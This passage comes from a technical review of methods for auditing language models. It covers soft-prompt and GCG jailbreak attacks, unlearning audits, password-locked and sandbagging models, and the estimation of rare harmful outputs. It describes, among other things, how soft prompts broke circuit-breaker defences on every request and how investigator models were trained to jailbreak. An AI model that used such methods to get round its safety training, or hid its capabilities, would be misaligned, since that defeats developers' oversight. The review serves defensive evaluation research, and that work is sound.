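One of the models that Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* had never seen TOFU. It could not know the answers, because TOFU's questions are about invented authors. The researchers started with one vector per question and doubled the number, up to 16, whenever 3,000 optimisation steps failed to produce the correct answer. The table gives the average number of vectors needed.

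| Version of the model | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| After unlearning, range over seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

Eliciting an answer took about the same number of soft prompt vectors whether the model had learned the answer, unlearned it or never seen it. No difference between these versions of the model was statistically significant. The number varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of more than three vectors, so the test could have missed a small difference, but an auditor would need a large difference to judge whether unlearning had worked.

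Random strings gave an even clearer result. One vector could force the model to output 150 random characters, more than any text in TOFU, and ten vectors could force over 400. Some strings needed several restarts, but none needed more than ten.

Chen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are too powerful to use for auditing unlearning. Their evidence is convincing for searches that target the answer itself, because the vectors can then store the answer. It doesn't refute the Harry Potter result, since Schwinn and colleagues kept the answers out of their targets. The doubts about that result concern guessing and the number of tries.

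Long text prompts can raise a similar problem. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier attack that used a variant of GCG to find a 100-token prefix. With this prefix, an unlearned model correctly answered almost 55% of nearly 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions. They calculate that the prefix could hold about 1,500 bits and that storing the correct answers would take about 1,430, so the prefix could in principle have contained the answers.

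Feng and colleagues trained a small model on a set of questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven of the questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the original model, which had not had this training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They see this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge.

More likely, the prefix made the model better at multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained without certain biology texts, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test. Optimising a prefix on seven questions could easily produce a habit like that, but it is hard to see how it would produce hundreds of separate answers. Either way, higher accuracy is poor evidence that the attack has recovered forgotten facts.

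*Deep Ignorance* (2025) also attacked its own models, which had been trained without most of the relevant facts. The researchers used 32 questions that they kept out of the test to optimise changes to the activations at several layers. This method is similar to soft prompt tuning but more powerful. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the model had to assess each answer without being shown the others. The researchers suspect that the attack had taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

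### Measuring distance by the number of vectors

A soft prompt might still reveal how close a model is to a behaviour, if behaviours that come naturally to it need fewer vectors. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, calls this number the conditional distance. For a model $M$, a set of task examples $D$ and a required loss $T$, it is

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{n : L(M, D, n) \le T\}$$

where $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss after training a soft prompt of $n$ vectors. Many tasks have no obvious value for $T$, so Nordby mostly looks for the point at which more vectors stop helping.

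The experiments used small models from the Pythia family and measured the loss on examples left out of training. In the table, the chess results come from a model with 160 million weights and the rest from one with 410 million.

| Vectors | Repeat one token | Repeat a nine-token phrase | Find a path through a grid | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 15.46 | 3.69 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
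| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.557 | 0.544 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.588 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | – | – | – | 0.91 |

Getting the model to repeat one token took very few vectors, while performance on chess kept improving up to 1,024. Even with that many vectors, the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors mostly improved surface features such as the format of the moves. A falling loss therefore may not show that a model has the ability the task is meant to measure.

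Nordby also tried to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by training soft prompts to help it predict ordinary web text. Without a soft prompt, the chat model's loss was 0.0245 higher than that of the base model, which had no chat training. With a 64-vector soft prompt for each model, the gap shrank to 0.0087. The prompted chat model still produced dialogue more often than the base model, so the soft prompt had only partly reversed the training.

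In another test, soft prompts did not improve the Pythia models' ordinary text prediction on the dataset they were trained on. Nordby expected this, since the models had already been optimised for that task, and suggests that a clear improvement could be a warning that a model is holding back.

Conditional distance depends heavily on the optimiser, which is its main weakness. Chen and colleagues needed about three vectors per TOFU answer with 3,000 steps, but only one or two with 10,000. The models and answers were the same, so the measured distance shrank only because the search ran longer. Nordby reports that most runs ended before the loss had settled, which may be why 64 vectors did worse than 16 on the grid task.

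Models of different sizes are also hard to compare. Larger models usually have longer embedding vectors, which can each carry more information, so a behaviour may look closer only because the unit is bigger. The measure is safer for comparing versions of one model under identical training. But Chen and colleagues found no difference even in that comparison for single answers, so conditional distance probably needs tasks with many different outputs.

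### Deliberately hidden capabilities

Models with known hidden abilities would make good tests for soft prompts, and researchers have built some. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) describes models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability. It could also unlock other abilities, including some hidden behind different passwords.

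*The Elicitation Game* made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking. It compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds vectors to a model's internal activations. Many of the methods worked on models that had only a password lock.

The best method depends on how the experimenters hid the ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on versions of the open model Mistral. On a password-locked version, putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% accuracy, and writing the first words of the model's answer gave 57%. Two kinds of fine-tuning averaged 28% and 39%, with large differences between runs. On a circuit-broken version, fine-tuning gave 55% and 58%, while the five examples gave 27%.

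No published study seems to have tried soft prompts on models like these. One reason may be that an experimenter who can feed in arbitrary vectors usually has the weights and can also fine-tune the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) makes this point about its own methods, which also need access to a model's internals.

Password-locked models would still be a particularly good test. The password's embeddings are a soft prompt that works, so a search with the same number of vectors in the same position would have a known solution. The experimenter could train the vectors on some questions and measure how much ability returned on the rest. If a soft prompt restored the ability on new questions but had no effect on a model that had never learned it, the ability must have come from the locked model.

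A rise in accuracy alone would not show that a model was hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some ordinary models also scored higher with apparently unrelated prompts, and models that were hiding an ability gained no more on average. The gains became informative only when the researchers compared each model with its version before fine-tuning.

### Why soft prompts rarely transfer between models

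A text trigger found on one model can be typed into any other, but a soft prompt can only be tried on models whose embeddings have the same length, and it usually fails even on those. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models with the same embedding length. They used eight models in three groups and repeated each attack five times. The soft prompts' strength on the original model varied a lot between runs, but even the strong ones mostly had no effect on the other models.

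Their explanation is that two models can compute the same function while representing it differently. Suppose a model's output is $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the text $x$ and $w$ is a list of weights. A second model can use $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^\top w$ instead, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both models give the same output for every text, and any text attack works equally well on both. If an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the second model's representation, however, its output becomes

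$$(Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x) + \delta) = w \cdot \phi(x) + w \cdot Q\delta$$

On the first model, the added term would be $w \cdot \delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first model, its effect on the second is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ as large. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect is under 2% as large and equally likely to push the output in the right or wrong direction.

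Real models aren't random rotations of each other, and a soft prompt passes through many layers that this equation leaves out. But the example shows why a soft prompt's failure to transfer is weak evidence about the second model, since the vector $Q^{-1}\delta$ would affect that model exactly as $\delta$ affected the first. An auditor therefore has to optimise a new soft prompt on each model, which is impossible for a model that accepts only text.

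The evidence that text transfers better is less direct. Gupta and colleagues rely partly on Zou and colleagues' earlier results with GCG, but they also optimised text triggers on pairs of vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and tried them on 14 others. A single trigger could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the model. Gupta and colleagues did not run GCG on the eight language models they had attacked with soft prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

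They also report that soft prompts can transfer between models whose representations closely match. A model and its fine-tuned version may often be similar enough, in which case an auditor could optimise a soft prompt on one and try it on the other.

### Controls for installed behaviour

The studies above tested several ways of checking whether a prompt uncovers a behaviour or installs it, but none used them all.

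| Study | Random targets | Model that never learned the target | New contexts | Different prompt lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | no | no | yes | 1, 5 and 20 vectors |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | no | 1 to 16 vectors |
| Nordby | made-up phrases | no | yes | 1 to 1,024 vectors |
| Gupta and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |
| Feng and colleagues (text prompts) | no | yes | yes | no |
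| *Deep Ignorance* (activations) | no | yes | yes | no |

Training soft prompts to produce random strings measures how much the vectors can make a model output regardless of its own tendencies. If a soft prompt can produce a random string as easily as a suspicious sentence of the same length, producing the sentence is no evidence of a hidden tendency. This control is easy to run because the experimenter only has to change the target.

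None of these studies seems to have tested a model with random weights. If a soft prompt could force the target from such a model, training could not be responsible for the behaviour. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because a random network may be unable to write any coherent sentence, even one that the vectors fully specify. A better control is a model trained normally but without the relevant facts, which *Deep Ignorance* built. Training one from scratch is expensive, but with invented facts, such as those in TOFU, an experimenter can use an existing model instead.

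Testing a soft prompt in new contexts is less conclusive if those contexts share patterns with the old ones. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on unseen questions about authors the training hadn't covered. A soft prompt could pick up the same patterns, so it is best to test in new contexts and also compare against a model that never learned the facts.

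Shorter soft prompts have less room to encode the answer and can also reduce overfitting, as in the Harry Potter tests. But even a short prompt could still install the behaviour itself, because a single vector is enough to make a model produce 150 random characters.

### Soft prompts as a worst-case test

In the post that introduced *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby argues that if large soft prompts can't make a model misbehave, users of a chat interface will find it very hard to do so. This holds for the best possible soft prompt of the same length as the user's prompt, but Nordby also warns that a failed search for a soft prompt doesn't guarantee it.

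According to Schwinn and colleagues, circuit breaking had rarely failed in its developers' tests, even against attacks on internal activations. Schwinn and colleagues then broke both protected models with soft prompts, using 2,000 steps instead of their usual 200. An evaluator who had stopped after the earlier attacks would have greatly overestimated the protection.

One argument against relying on soft prompts is that they measure a danger hardly anyone faces. In their study of reward models, Tiwari and colleagues moved from free vectors to real tokens because, they write, continuous embeddings "do not appear in real-world settings". This is a good reason to discount soft prompts when a company offers a model only through a text interface. It is a weaker reason for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can feed in vectors. But that person can also fine-tune the model, so the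 main extra danger from soft prompts is that they take little time and compute.

Soft prompts may be too strong to be a useful test of safety training. Schwinn and colleagues' attack succeeded on every request for all five models, so we can't tell from its success rate whether circuit breaking helped. The number of steps the attack needs, or the size of the change to the vectors, might separate the models better. Schwinn and colleagues say in the first version of their paper that they had not examined whether more robust models need larger changes.

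If a thorough search finds no soft prompt that works, that is useful evidence of safety, but finding one is mainly a reason to look for text that does the same. Schwinn and colleagues used a soft prompt to help find such text. Converting its vectors to their nearest tokens did not work, so they had Llama-2 write text prompts while the soft prompt was in place. With 200 attempts per request, these text prompts succeeded on 43.6% of requests that the soft prompt had not been trained on.

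## Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will produce a bad output. A single input that produces one gives almost no information about this. If the model uses greedy decoding and $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under a chosen distribution, the frequency of output $y$ is

$$P(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = y]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model answers $x$ with $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Finding one working input proves only that $P(y)$ is at least $p(x)$. Suppose GCG returns a garbled 20-token trigger, and each of its tokens has a probability of about one in 100,000 in ordinary text. Its $p(x)$ is then $10^{-100}$. All the other inputs might add nothing to that, or they might bring the total to one in 10,000.

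Random sampling gives an upper limit on the probability of an output. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, shows that if $n$ samples contain no example of the output, then with 95% confidence its probability is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. For 8,192 samples, that is one in 2,700. If a GCG run succeeds but 8,192 random samples contain no example, the probability could still be anywhere from $10^{-100}$ to one in 2,700.

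### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution $q$, under which the output is common, and gives each one a weight that corrects for the change. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $q(x)$ gives

$$P(y) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = y] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = y]\right]$$

This holds as long as $q$ can produce every input that leads to $y$ and has nonzero probability under $p$. To estimate the probability of $y$, one draws $N$ inputs from $q$, adds up the weights $p(x)/q(x)$ of those that produce $y$, and divides by $N$.

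Suppose each input is three words, drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and a model answers "moon" only when all three belong to a group of ten night words, such as "owl" and "lantern". The true probability is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. Now use a distribution that picks a night word half the time at each position, so that one draw in eight has three of them. Each night word had a probability of 1/1,000 and now has 1/20, so a successful input gets a weight of $(1/50)^3$, or 0.000008. The expected estimate is

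$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.000008 = 0.000001$$

which is correct. With 1,000 draws, the typical error is about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 140 million draws to do as well.

The method can fail badly if $q$ rarely draws some of the inputs that produce the output. Suppose the model also answers "moon" to any three of 20 sea words, which raises the true probability to nine in a million. Because $q$ favours night words, it draws three sea words only about once in a million tries. A run of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss them and give an estimate of about one in a million, a ninth of the true value. If a run does include one, that input has a weight of about 7.8 and raises the estimate to nearly 0.8%, almost 900 times the true value. The estimates are still correct on average over many runs, but hardly any single run comes close to the true probability.

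Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{P})}{P^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is how often the output occurs under $q$. The term $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly $q$ covers the different ways of producing the output, and it is zero if $q$ makes them all more likely by the same factor. With night words alone, $r$ is 1/8, $\chi^2$ is zero and the bracket equals 7. The sea words raise the bracket to about 770,000, although $r$ is still 1/8. A search that settles on the first kind of trigger it finds would therefore make a poor $q$, even if that trigger works reliably.

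### Two samplers that use gradients

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimates of this kind where they could check the answers. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of inputs 21 to 34 tokens long. One distribution consisted of hexadecimal characters, one of English words, and one of Python code ending in a colon. In all eight, the tokens were independent of one another.

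The task was to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token first. To get the true frequencies, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with frequencies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At the lower end, the "true" frequency is based on only about four occurrences. The estimators got about $2^{16}$ (65,536) forward passes, in which even the most common targets would appear less than once on average.

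The simpler sampler, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts the probability of each token separately.

1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current distribution, which at first is the original one.
2. For every token at every position, use the gradient to estimate how much that token would raise the target's logit. This is HotFlip's estimate, averaged over the batch.
3. Combine the result with those from earlier batches, giving recent ones more weight, to get a score $s_i(x_i)$ for token $x_i$ at position $i$.
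4. Set the new distribution to $q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\exp(s_i(x_i)/T)$ and return to step 1.

The temperature $T$ controls how far the sampler departs from the original distribution. With $T = 1$, if one token scores 3 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 20. The final estimate is the average of the importance sampling estimates from 256 batches.

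ITGIS can miss combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no token is good on its own, so the scores barely change. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead scores the input as a whole, using

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\exp(z_y(x)/T)$$

where $z_y(x)$ is the target's logit. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because that would require the logit for every possible input. MHIS reaches it by a random walk that changes one token at a time, much as GCG does.

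1. Pick a random position in the current input $x$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the target's logit at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token $v$ with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\exp(g_v/T)$. This gives a proposed input $x'$.
4. Run the model on $x'$ and calculate
$$\rho = \frac{q(x')}{q(x)} \cdot \frac{\phi(x \mid x')}{\phi(x' \mid x)}$$
where $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$.
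5. Move to $x'$ if $\rho$ is at least 1. Otherwise move with probability $\rho$, or stay and count $x$ again.

GCG could not replace this walk because it always moves to the best candidate in its batch. That leaves no practical way to calculate $q(x)$, how often it would visit a given input, which is needed for the weight. The acceptance rule in steps 4 and 5 solves this problem by making the walk visit inputs in proportion to $q$ in the long run. For example, if $x'$ is twice as likely as $x$ under $q$, but the gradient proposes the swap from $x$ to $x'$ eight times as often as the reverse, then $\rho$ is 0.25 and the walk accepts a quarter of these proposals.

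The weight of an input is $Z\exp(-z_y(x)/T)$, where the constant $Z$ is the same for all inputs. MHIS estimates $Z$ from the same samples, which makes the final estimate

$$\hat{P}(y) = \frac{\sum_{\text{hits}} \exp(-z_y(x)/T)}{\sum_{\text{all samples}} \exp(-z_y(x)/T)}$$

where the hits are the samples that produce the target. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel and discarded the first third of each, since the early steps still depend on the starting point.

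### Estimates that need no example

The study's other two estimators run the model on random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or logits, and extrapolate to the rare case, without searching for an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then fits a normal distribution to these gaps to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

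Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the vector just before the model's last step. It splits each sampled vector into the part along one well-chosen direction and the remainder, and treats the two as independent. This lets it pair every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. It then calculates what share of them would produce the target.

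Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat{P}$ of a true probability $P$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $P/\hat{P} - \ln(P/\hat{P}) - 1$. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table shows average losses over the eight distributions. The top row is the best constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
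|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS and MHIS both beat QLD at every model size, and GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent.

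One of the eight distributions fits this explanation well. Its inputs list words by letter, such as "A for American R for Return", and end with a random letter followed by "for". A model that has learned to repeat the word listed for that letter responds to the letter and the word together. ITGIS did better on this distribution with one layer (0.80 against 1.23), but much worse with four (2.30 against 0.55). But ITGIS did better on Spanish text at all three sizes, so model size isn't the only factor.

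The samplers also used more computing than the budget suggests, because they need backward passes and a separate run for every target, whereas QLD reuses one set of samples for all 256 targets. More samples would not have let QLD catch up, though, since its accuracy levelled off below the samplers'. This suggests that its independence assumption was the main source of error.

Even so, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is more interested in methods like QLD, and says in its post on the study that this is why it didn't try more advanced samplers. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large for any search to find all the catastrophic ones.

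ARC's model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input is the extreme case. Changing one character of the input unpredictably changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, so an input whose hash nearly matches a target hash is no better a place to search from than any other. A sampler would find no matches and estimate the target's probability as zero, whereas treating the hashes as random numbers gives the right frequency. But that calculation would be wrong if someone had also trained the model to output the target hash for one particular sentence, and the true probability could then be vastly higher.

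The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that auditors would not know these probabilities in practice. They repeated the tests without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Both samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD tended to overestimate.

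Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that works on activations. It splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

where $s$ is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, the levels $L_k$ rise to zero, and $L_0$ is minus infinity. Nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give $10^{-9}$. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and moves the copies around at random.

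When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of error is worse before choosing an estimator.

### Longer outputs and larger models

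A single token from a four-layer model is a long way from a harmful answer by a chatbot. Work from 2026 covers whole responses, but it fixes the input and estimates how often random sampling produces the behaviour. The second distribution is then another language model $g$, and the weight of a response is the product of its token-level ratios:

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{g(y \mid x)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{g(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

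Small differences add up quickly. If each ratio is 1.05, the weight of a 200-token response is about 17,000.

Angell and colleagues made $g$ by adding a vector to the target model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mixed the steered model's predictions with the original model's and could switch back to the original after the first few tokens. On five chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B, their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

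They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about one in eight million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 28%. The lower estimate is uncertain because the 10,000 ordinary samples they used as a check are too few to confirm a probability that small. Ordinary sampling did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers.

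Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, that they could also establish independently. They made $g$ by training the model's weights to raise a score related to the event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For one group of events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. After training, 128 samples from GPT-2 usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They tested models only up to 2.6 billion parameters because measuring the spread of the estimates takes many repeated runs.

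*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses a random walk, as MHIS does, but over whole responses. Its experiments measured the readability of children's stories from a small model. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it found no examples of any event with a probability below about $10^{-5}$. A walk that makes local changes can easily miss an isolated group of responses.

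### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Estimates for single queries do not predict what will happen across millions of different ones. To forecast this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small sample. They call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. For $n$ queries, they aim to estimate $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches.

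Their method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, when $\psi$ is high. Setting this share to $1/n$ gives

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad -\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

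Since $a$ is negative, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. In base 10, $-\log Q(n)$ has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. The forecast is then about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

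Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. Most of the tests used two Claude models and their base versions. The behaviour was producing a particular sentence of dangerous chemical or biological information, chosen because the probability of a fixed sentence can be computed in one forward pass.

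The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by an average of about 3.5 orders of magnitude or more. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

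A model can word the same information in many ways, so they ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues see their sampler as a way to estimate such probabilities with less compute. They used it on 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well.

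Jones and colleagues assume that the queries after release come from the same distribution as the sample. They forecast at most about three orders of magnitude ahead, so extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion is untested. The method would fail on a planted trigger. If one query in a million contains the trigger and the rest have no tendency towards the behaviour, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries contain no evidence of it. Optimisation might find that trigger, but Jones and colleagues note that it can also find cases too rare to come up in practice.

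### The propensity bound

An investigator model's success rate depends on the prompts it writes, so it doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The propensity bound, which Transluce introduced in 2025, uses these prompts to calculate a lower limit on how often the behaviour occurs when the investigator writes the prompts.

The bound also serves as a reward for training investigators when almost all their early prompts fail. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explains that sampling from a separate proposal model $g$, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target model, gives a smoother reward. Burzyński and colleagues describe the reward as the judge's score for a response from $g$ plus a correction for how likely the target model is to write that response.

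The bound follows from importance sampling and one inequality. Let $\pi$ be the investigator's distribution over prompts, and let $s(x, y)$ be the judge's score on a scale from just above 0 to 1. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[s(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim g(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log s(x,y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{g(y \mid x)}\right]$$

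The left side is the logarithm of the target model's average score. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, this average is roughly the frequency of the behaviour.

Suppose the target model can show the behaviour in 1,000 different responses to a prompt, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the true frequency is one in 1,000. If $g$ always writes the same one of these responses, the bound is one in a million, which is valid but 1,000 times lower than the true frequency. If $g$ writes all 1,000 equally often, the bound is exactly one in 1,000. Poor coverage makes the result worse, as it does with importance sampling, but here the expected value is never too high.

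Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* lists Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models among those it tested, and describes the investigators' prompts as realistic. Realistic prompts can still be rare. Training moves $\pi$ towards prompts that elicit the behaviour, so the bound may be high even if users hardly ever write anything similar. A bound for users would require knowing how often they write these prompts compared with the investigator. If users wrote each one at least a millionth as often, the bound for users would be a millionth of the investigator's.

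### Why soft prompts have no frequency

A soft prompt can't give even the weak lower bound on how often the output occurs that a GCG trigger gives. Its vectors almost never match the embeddings of real tokens, so its probability under any distribution of text is zero. Its importance sampling weight $p(x)/q(x)$ would also be zero, so it would add nothing to the estimate however reliably it produced the output.

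One could instead define a distribution over vectors, such as random noise around the embeddings of real prompts. This would give the frequency of the behaviour on noisy vectors, which no user sends. QLD and the method of Parulekar and Liu also use vectors, but they fit their distributions to activations that real inputs produce. They therefore still estimate how often the behaviour occurs on text, although the estimates can be wrong if the fit is poor.

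Soft prompts could still help estimate how often a model produces a behaviour in response to a fixed text prompt. A model with a soft prompt is another distribution over responses, so it could serve as $g$. Each response is ordinary text with a known probability both with and without the soft prompt, so the weights would correct for the soft prompt's influence. However, the soft prompt would have to make many versions of the behaviour more likely. One trained to force a single target string would leave the other versions uncovered, like the sea words in the earlier example.

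## How to set up a fair comparison

When Li and colleagues compared their investigator with GCG, the two methods differed in model, prompt length and number of tries. Such mismatches easily happen by accident because each method has its own usual prompt length, number of tries and way of scoring. The best way to avoid them is to settle these choices before running any search, starting with the question the comparison should answer, because the other choices depend on it.

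### The question and the targets

A comparison needs a question whose answer is a single number, such as "For what share of these strings does each method find a working trigger within $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs?" The experimenter should settle on the question before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever measure makes the new method look best. On Li and colleagues' web texts, for example, the DPO investigator does better on average score, but the combined one does better on best-of-25 score. Someone who only wants to know whether any input produces a given output doesn't need to rank the methods and should pool their successes.

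Exact target strings suit GCG, which needs a string to compute its loss, while written criteria suit an investigator, which can choose the wording of the response. A study that uses both kinds of target should report the results for each separately, because an average would depend on the proportion of each.

Targets can also favour a trained method by resembling its training data. Li and colleagues trained one jailbreak investigator on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that may include human-written attacks, and another on UltraChat, which is entirely synthetic. Both succeeded on all 50 harmful requests with Llama-3.1-8B, the model they had trained against. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the WildChat investigator succeeded on 26% of the requests and the UltraChat investigator on none. Some of the WildChat investigator's success on Claude may therefore have come from human-written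 attacks in its training data.

The experimenter should tune on one set of targets and test on another. Recording each target's length and its log-probability after an ordinary prompt also helps, because a method that outperforms the others only on targets that were already fairly likely is of little use for finding rare behaviour.

### Access, length and allowed tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, set access rules for comparing five methods. The attacker sends one text message and cannot write the start of the model's reply, remove the developer's system prompt or change the chat template (the fixed markers around each turn). Without such rules, a method that writes the first words of the reply is credited with part of the target that the model didn't generate.

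The same template can produce different inputs on different days. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for running attacks on language models, warns that some templates insert the current date, which changes the text around a trigger. The toolbox stores every token the model received, so others can repeat the test exactly.

Length limits are easy to overlook, but all methods should have the same maximum length, or each should run at several lengths. Boreiko and colleagues instead followed each method's usual settings, which gave 20 tokens to GCG, 40 to BEAST, and 25 to PRS, the random search from Adaptive Attacks. BEAST did worse than GCG despite having twice as many tokens, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the ranking of these two. Any ban on certain tokens, such as those in the target, should also apply to every method.

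### A limit on unnatural text

If only plausible inputs count, the limit has to be the same for every method and every model. Boreiko and colleagues built one from a trillion tokens of text by counting how often each token follows another. They added one to every count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. For a window of eight tokens, the score is

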